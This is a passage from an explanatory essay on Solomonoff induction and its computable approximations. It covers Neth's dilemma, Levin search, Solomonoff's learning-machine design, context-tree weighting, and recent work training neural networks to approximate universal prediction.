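Solomonoff could reply that producing the defeating sequence by the diagonal method takes more computation than the predictor itself uses. To write the nth symbol, a program must first run the predictor for its full T(n) steps. Perhaps most sources of real data do less computing than this, in which case the predictor may still learn them.

A sequence built to defeat an approximation may still be easy to compute, because there may be a faster way to produce it than running the approximation. For example, the diagonal method applied to Laplace's rule gives 010101..., which needs almost no computing. To fail only on sequences that are hard to compute, an approximation must be designed to learn every source below some time limit. Legg's 2006 predictor is designed this way, and only a source that keeps exceeding its limit of 2^n steps can defeat it.

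A time limit narrows the class of sources that the guarantee covers. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post on adapting the theory to limited resources, describes a time-limited predictor as choosing only among programs that stay within the limit. We don't know that the true program is one of them, so the guarantee is weaker.

Even a source well within the limit can be very hard to learn, because finding a program may take far longer than running it. For example, a cipher can turn a secret 128-bit key into a long stream of random-looking bits, and a cheap computer can produce millions of these bits per second. If the program and key together take 2,128 bits to describe, P_M's expected total squared error is at most about 740, however long the stream is. But a predictor that tries keys one at a time may have to try all 2^128, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion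 keys per second. Until it finds the key, it does no better than guessing, and cross-validation doesn't show that there is a pattern left to find.

In the 1985 notes, Solomonoff treats computing time as an objection separate from incomputability. He thought that training on suitable problems could reduce the system's computing time to that of any other equally accurate method. That may be true where earlier problems help solve later ones, but a well-chosen cryptographic key is unrelated to anything the system has seen before.

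The reply succeeds for sources that are quick to run and whose programs are easy to find. Much useful data may come from such sources, but that is a much stronger assumption about the world than the convergence theorem requires. The theorem requires only that some program describes the source.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics call P_M subjective because it depends on the choice of reference machine. Defenders usually answer that the predictions from any two machines converge on data from any source a program can describe. When critics object instead that P_M is incomputable, defenders answer that one can use a computable approximation. But a computable approximation loses completeness, which also weakens the convergence answer to the charge of subjectivity.

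The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that a defender of Solomonoff induction can't rely on both convergence and computable approximations. As Sterkenburg explains, two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when a computable source generates the data.

Suppose Alice and Bob each use a computable approximation, and the data are the sequence that defeats Alice's. Bob's reference machine has a short program for this sequence, and his time limit is long enough to run it. Bob's system learns the sequence and soon gives each correct symbol a probability close to 1, while Alice's never gives it more than 0.5. Their predictions stay almost 0.5 apart, however much data they both see.

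Alice's predictions stay the same even if we say that her real probabilities are P_M's and her computer is only a tool for working them out. More computing would bring her estimate for any fixed string to P_M's value, so her disagreement with Bob could be attributed to unfinished arithmetic. But she always has to act on an unfinished estimate, because on this sequence the next symbol arrives before she can complete the calculation.

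Alice and Bob could instead agree to use only approximations that learn every source computable within a shared time limit. Their predictions would then converge on data from any of those sources, whichever machines they had chosen. This guarantees agreement only if the source falls within the limit, which they have no general way to check.

The best reply is to stop using convergence as a defence. Solomonoff could do this because he had come to see the choice of machine as the right place to put prior knowledge. If Alice and Bob start with different experience, he doesn't need to promise that they will eventually agree. He can accept the charge of subjectivity and answer only the charge of incomputability. This resolves the dilemma for him, but it doesn't help anyone who wants P_M to be an objective starting point for all reasoners.

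In 2010 Solomonoff said he chose algorithmic probability because it was the only complete method he knew of. No computable approximation is complete, so the case for using one has to rest on how well it predicts instead. He had already proposed that test in the 1997 summary in the *Abstracts*, where he wrote that "Do they work?" is the main question about these techniques.

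## What Solomonoff and later authors concluded for the design of AI

Building an approximation to P_M is the way to find out whether such approximations work. In 1986 Solomonoff described the machine he had in mind, and he revised it in 2010. It solves problems by searching for programs and is meant to search faster as it gains experience.

### Searching through all programs

In 1986 Solomonoff divided the machine's problems into two kinds. In an inversion problem, the machine is given a program and a desired output, and must find an input that produces that output. Solving x + sin x = 3 is an inversion problem, and so is proving a theorem, because a proof is an input that makes a proof-checking program answer "yes". In an optimisation problem, the machine must find the best answer it can before a deadline, such as the cheapest rocket design it can find within five years. Finding a theory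 to fit some data is also an optimisation problem.

In the 2010 version, the machine is given pairs of inputs and outputs and looks for a program that turns each input into its output. Candidates come from a general programming language such as Lisp or Forth, so they include programs that never stop. A restricted language in which every program finishes would be easier to search, but a program could list all the programs in that language, so the machine would be incomplete from the start. In a general language, a long enough search can reach any program.

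The order in which a search tests programs matters a great deal. Suppose a casino offers many bets on the same prize, each with its own price d and probability of winning p. Solomonoff shows that placing the bets with the highest p/d first minimizes the average amount spent before winning. In a search, running time t replaces price, so the best order is by p/t, highest first. But nobody knows a program's running time before running it, and some programs never stop.

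Levin search, which Solomonoff adapted from a method Leonid Levin published in 1973, deals with this by using a rising time limit:

1. Choose a small time limit, T.
2. Run each candidate for at most T times its probability, and check whether it solves the problem.
3. If none does, double T and start again.

The table shows the seconds each candidate gets in a made-up search with only three candidates.

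| T | A: p = 1/2, never stops | B: p = 1/4, wrong after 1.5 s | C: p = 1/8, right after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 (finishes) | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 1.5 | 3 (finishes) |

The whole search takes about 45 seconds. Program A uses up 31.5 of them, but it can't block the search.

The candidates' probabilities add up to at most 1, so a round with limit T takes at most T seconds, and all the rounds so far take at most 2T. A solution with running time t and probability p is found in the first round where T exceeds t/p. Solomonoff puts the total at no more than 2t/p, which is 48 seconds in the example. This is right if the last T is only just above t/p, but doubling can take T up to 2t/p, so the guaranteed bound is 4t/p. Another version runs all the candidates side by side, giving each a share of the computer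 equal to its probability. It takes only t/p seconds but needs far more memory.

Solomonoff concluded in 1986 that no search with the same information could be more than twice as fast as his. He warned that a superficial reader might take this as a claim to have solved most of AI. The result assumes that the probabilities already contain everything useful that anyone knows about the problem, and putting that knowledge in is most of the work.

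### Learning from solved problems

The machine stores its knowledge in what Solomonoff called the guiding probability distribution, which assigns each candidate program a probability. At first, if the language allows k symbols at some point in a program, each gets probability 1/k. After solving each problem, the machine updates the distribution to make the parts of successful programs more probable.

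One of Solomonoff's 1986 examples is learning arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, +: 76". The machine has seven symbols, three for the items before the colon and four for the arithmetic operations. The program "first item, second item, add" therefore starts with a probability of 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1/343. Every solution begins with the first item and then the second, so after enough examples those two symbols get probabilities close to 1. The last symbol depends on the sign in the input, and once its probability is conditioned on that sign, the whole program has a probability close to 1.

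Finding such regularities amounts to compressing the list of past solutions, since more probable symbols get shorter codes. Halving the length of a program's description raises its probability from p to √p. Solomonoff gives the example of a program that takes t = 10^−6 seconds to test and has a probability of p = 10^−16. Finding it takes about t/p = 10^10 seconds, or over 300 years. If halving the description raises the probability to 10^−8, the search takes about 100 seconds.

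He based the factor of two on prediction by partial matching (PPM), a compression method that predicts each symbol from the few before it. PPM had compressed a 71-kilobyte Lisp file by a factor of 6.33. Much of that came from long function names, which would not help the search, but he guessed that the rest would still give a factor of more than two, perhaps three. A factor of three would cut the search to about 0.2 seconds. However, he noted that high compression came from long files, so a machine that has solved only a few problems can't be expected to get this speed-up. The speed-up is also small for a solution that has almost nothing in common with earlier ones.

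A fuller version of the machine keeps several programs for each problem. Two programs for each of ten problems give 2^10, or 1,024, ways to describe the whole set of solutions. The machine compresses all of these descriptions and predicts with a weighted average of the shortest 30 or so. Solomonoff wanted to keep so many mainly because a model that did badly on past problems may contain parts that a later model needs. He says scientists often build new theories from pieces of discarded ones.

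The machine also needs its problems in a suitable order, which Solomonoff called a training sequence. If the trainer knows a solution, t/p gives an upper estimate of how long the machine will take to find one. He called this estimate the "conceptual jump size". When the jump is too large, the trainer adds easier problems whose solutions are parts of the harder problem's solution. The trainer can plan a sequence backwards by breaking the solution to a difficult problem into simpler and simpler functions until only the language's basic instructions are left, then presenting the resulting problems in reverse order. Solomonoff wanted to begin with elementary algebra and continue through equations and calculus, adding English sentences about algebra once the machine had learned the subject. He advised against using fast parallel computers on hard problems early on, because success would then depend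 more on hardware than on learning.

### What he had built

Most of this remained a plan, and Solomonoff wrote in 1986 that "very little has been programmed." The only program written for the system compressed text by defining new symbols for common sequences. He had also worked on training sequences and adapted an existing AI program, which learned structures from examples, to use probabilities. In a 2002 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he says that simple Levin search is practical only for very small problems, because its running time grows exponentially with problem size. The design therefore depends on the updates making hard problems effectively smaller.

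By 2010 Solomonoff had worked mainly on training sequences for elementary algebra. He thought PPM needed much modification before it could recognise useful parts of programs and when to use them, and he found the changes easy to specify but hard to make run quickly. A second phase, in which the machine would improve its own guiding distribution, was still to come. He nevertheless wrote that his methods for designing training sequences, updating the distribution and measuring learning were adequate for designing a true artificial general intelligence. He supported this claim only by argument, as the paper reports no test of a complete system.

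### Narrowing the class of models

Some later researchers avoided the search by choosing a class of models small enough for exact calculation. The standard example for binary data is a predictor called context-tree weighting. Each of its models is a tree that uses up to D of the most recent symbols to assign a probability to the next one. There are 458,330 such trees for D = 5. The method mixes the predictions of all the trees, with more weight on smaller ones, yet the computation per symbol grows only in proportion to D. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues combined this predictor with a planner that simulates possible futures to build an agent that learns how its surroundings respond to its actions.

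Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors* that context-tree weighting is universal only for sources whose next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones. Suppose the limit D is 24 and the data alternate between fifty 0s and fifty 1s. A block of 0s contains 27 points at which the last 24 symbols are all 0s, and the next symbol is a 1 at only one of them. The predictor can't tell these points apart, so it settles on a probability of 1/27 for a 1 and is badly wrong at the end of every block. Its total squared error grows by about 0.96 per block forever, whereas P_M would learn the pattern.

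### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took the opposite approach and kept the class of programs broad. No program can calculate P_M, but it is easy to sample from it by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording what it prints. They trained neural networks to predict such samples. The training loss is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the actual next symbol, and the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture that produced the samples. A network that learned the task perfectly would therefore give the mixture's predictions without searching for programs.

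Some random programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped every program after 1,000 steps. They used a language with seven instructions, allowed each program 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. They compared five kinds of network in three sizes, training each on 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128).

Larger networks generally did better. On the outputs of random programs, all of them had a lower loss than a loose upper limit on that of Solomonoff's predictor, whose exact loss nobody can compute. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, transferred some of what they had learned to 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small.

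The most precise test used data from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. Large Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time) matched it almost exactly after training on this data. Networks can learn to average correctly over a large class of models when the right answer is available for comparison. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method. The diagonal argument shows that the networks do not share it, because a trained network is a computable predictor.

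In a follow-up, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the random programs with LSTMs that had random weights. These networks turn random characters into partly predictable text, and passing that text through more random networks adds further structure. A Transformer trained only on this text predicted six simple datasets better than chance. On some but not all of them, it also beat a Markov model, which predicts from the last few characters. Performance improved with scale. Bloem also found that networks pre-trained this way learned faster and generalised better when they later trained on real data.

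A trained network never matches its target mixture exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much prediction error this mismatch can add. Let η be the network's extra loss in bits compared with the mixture, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over the training distribution. For binary data, the extra total squared error, averaged over sources in the same way, is at most about 0.35η. But for a single source with a description length of k bits, the extra error can be as large as roughly η × 2^k.

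The proof uses a predictor that copies the mixture except after one rare opening. Suppose this opening has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and the predictor gives both symbols a probability of 0.5 for the 10,000 predictions that follow it. This adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, but the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On a fixed sequence that begins with the opening, however, those 10,000 predictions alone give a total squared error of 2,500, whereas P_M's limit for a 20-bit source is about 7.

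Li and Teng prove that if a predictor's η is finite, its total error is finite on every source in the mixture. The diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can achieve this for the full universal mixture, so none can keep η finite on sequences of unlimited length. Li and Teng's result is therefore useful for limited mixtures, like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, or for sequences of fixed length.

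It also gives designers a reason to train more on rare but important problems. If a family of problems makes up a millionth of the training distribution, the mismatch adds around a million times η to the error limit. Raising the family's share to a tenth reduces this to around ten times η.

### Do ordinary networks prefer short programs?

Networks trained on ordinary data may already resemble approximations to P_M. As Sterkenburg describes their 2025 work, Mingard and colleagues randomly sampled the weights of networks that compute functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and looked at which functions resulted. Simple functions were much more common, and the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−complexity), which resembles Solomonoff's weighting. The way they sampled the weights made little difference. They suggest that if real data are simple in the same sense, this bias toward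 simple functions would help explain why networks predict new data well.

They measured complexity with Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated strings. By that measure the binary digits of π look as complex as coin flips, although a short program can print them. The result is therefore good evidence that these networks favour repetitive functions, but only weak evidence that they favour short programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a similar objection for language models, since accurate prediction alone does not show that a model weights programs by their length.

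*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* offers some evidence in the other direction. In small networks with two-valued weights, a measure designed to detect algorithmic patterns often followed the training loss more closely than entropy, a purely statistical measure, did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels so there was nothing to learn. They limit the finding to small networks of this type.

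Neural networks now compress text better than PPM, the method Solomonoff planned to use. In 2010 he noted that versions of PPM were among the best entries in Marcus Hutter's contest to compress text from Wikipedia. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks now lead the contest. A guiding distribution built today could therefore start from a better compressor, and in Solomonoff's design, better compression of past solutions means shorter searches.

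### Is algorithmic probability a gold standard?

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Designers can try to get closer to this standard but can't reach it. Algorithmic probability has inspired some working systems. For instance, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network.

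Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to P_M under some choice of reference machine. For example, Laplace's rule only counts symbols, but one can build a universal machine on which the one-bit description "0" means Laplace's rule and every other description begins with a 1 followed by a thousand 0s. An approximation that considers descriptions of up to 1,000 bits will find only Laplace's rule. Raising the limit eventually brings in every other program, so Laplace's rule is a first approximation to P_M on that machine.

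The machine adds about 1,000 bits to the description of every other pattern, so a defender could reply that it is rigged. But that is a reason to avoid it only for people who expect other patterns. For someone predicting tosses of a bent coin, the machine is an excellent choice. Solomonoff accepted that choosing a machine means deciding what to expect. Sterkenburg thinks designers should therefore ask what biases a system has and what data they suit. Without such guidance, he says, the advice to approximate P_M means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

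Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, see more value in the ideal. They argue that it helps explain why a training goal as simple as predicting the next symbol produces such capable systems. To predict varied data well, a network has to learn something about the processes that generated them. Their evidence includes a test of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text. Without further training, it compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model, and PNG and FLAC compress better once it is included. Still, a system that had learned only the statistics of written text should not beat specialised formats on images and sound.

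Genewein and colleagues also rely on a theorem from the 2024 work, which allows designers to favour some random programs over others without losing universality in the ideal case. Choosing programs this way raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. The theorem also supports Sterkenburg, because its proof shows that favouring certain programs is equivalent to switching to another universal machine. Induction is complete with either machine, so completeness gives no reason to switch.

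Solomonoff gives specific design advice, such as testing candidates in order of p/t, keeping several models and compressing old solutions. But the time limit for Levin search holds for any list of candidates with probabilities, whether or not the list is complete, so designers can use these methods without accepting P_M as their standard.

Some of the best evidence for Sterkenburg's advice comes from the defenders' own experiments. The LSTMs and Transformers that matched context-tree weighting had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs got worse gradually, while the Transformers failed badly, probably because of how they represent a symbol's position. Context-tree weighting works at any length, so this difference could not be predicted from the ideal. Genewein and colleagues accept that a network's behaviour outside its training conditions depends on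 the biases of its architecture, even if it matched the ideal predictor perfectly within them.
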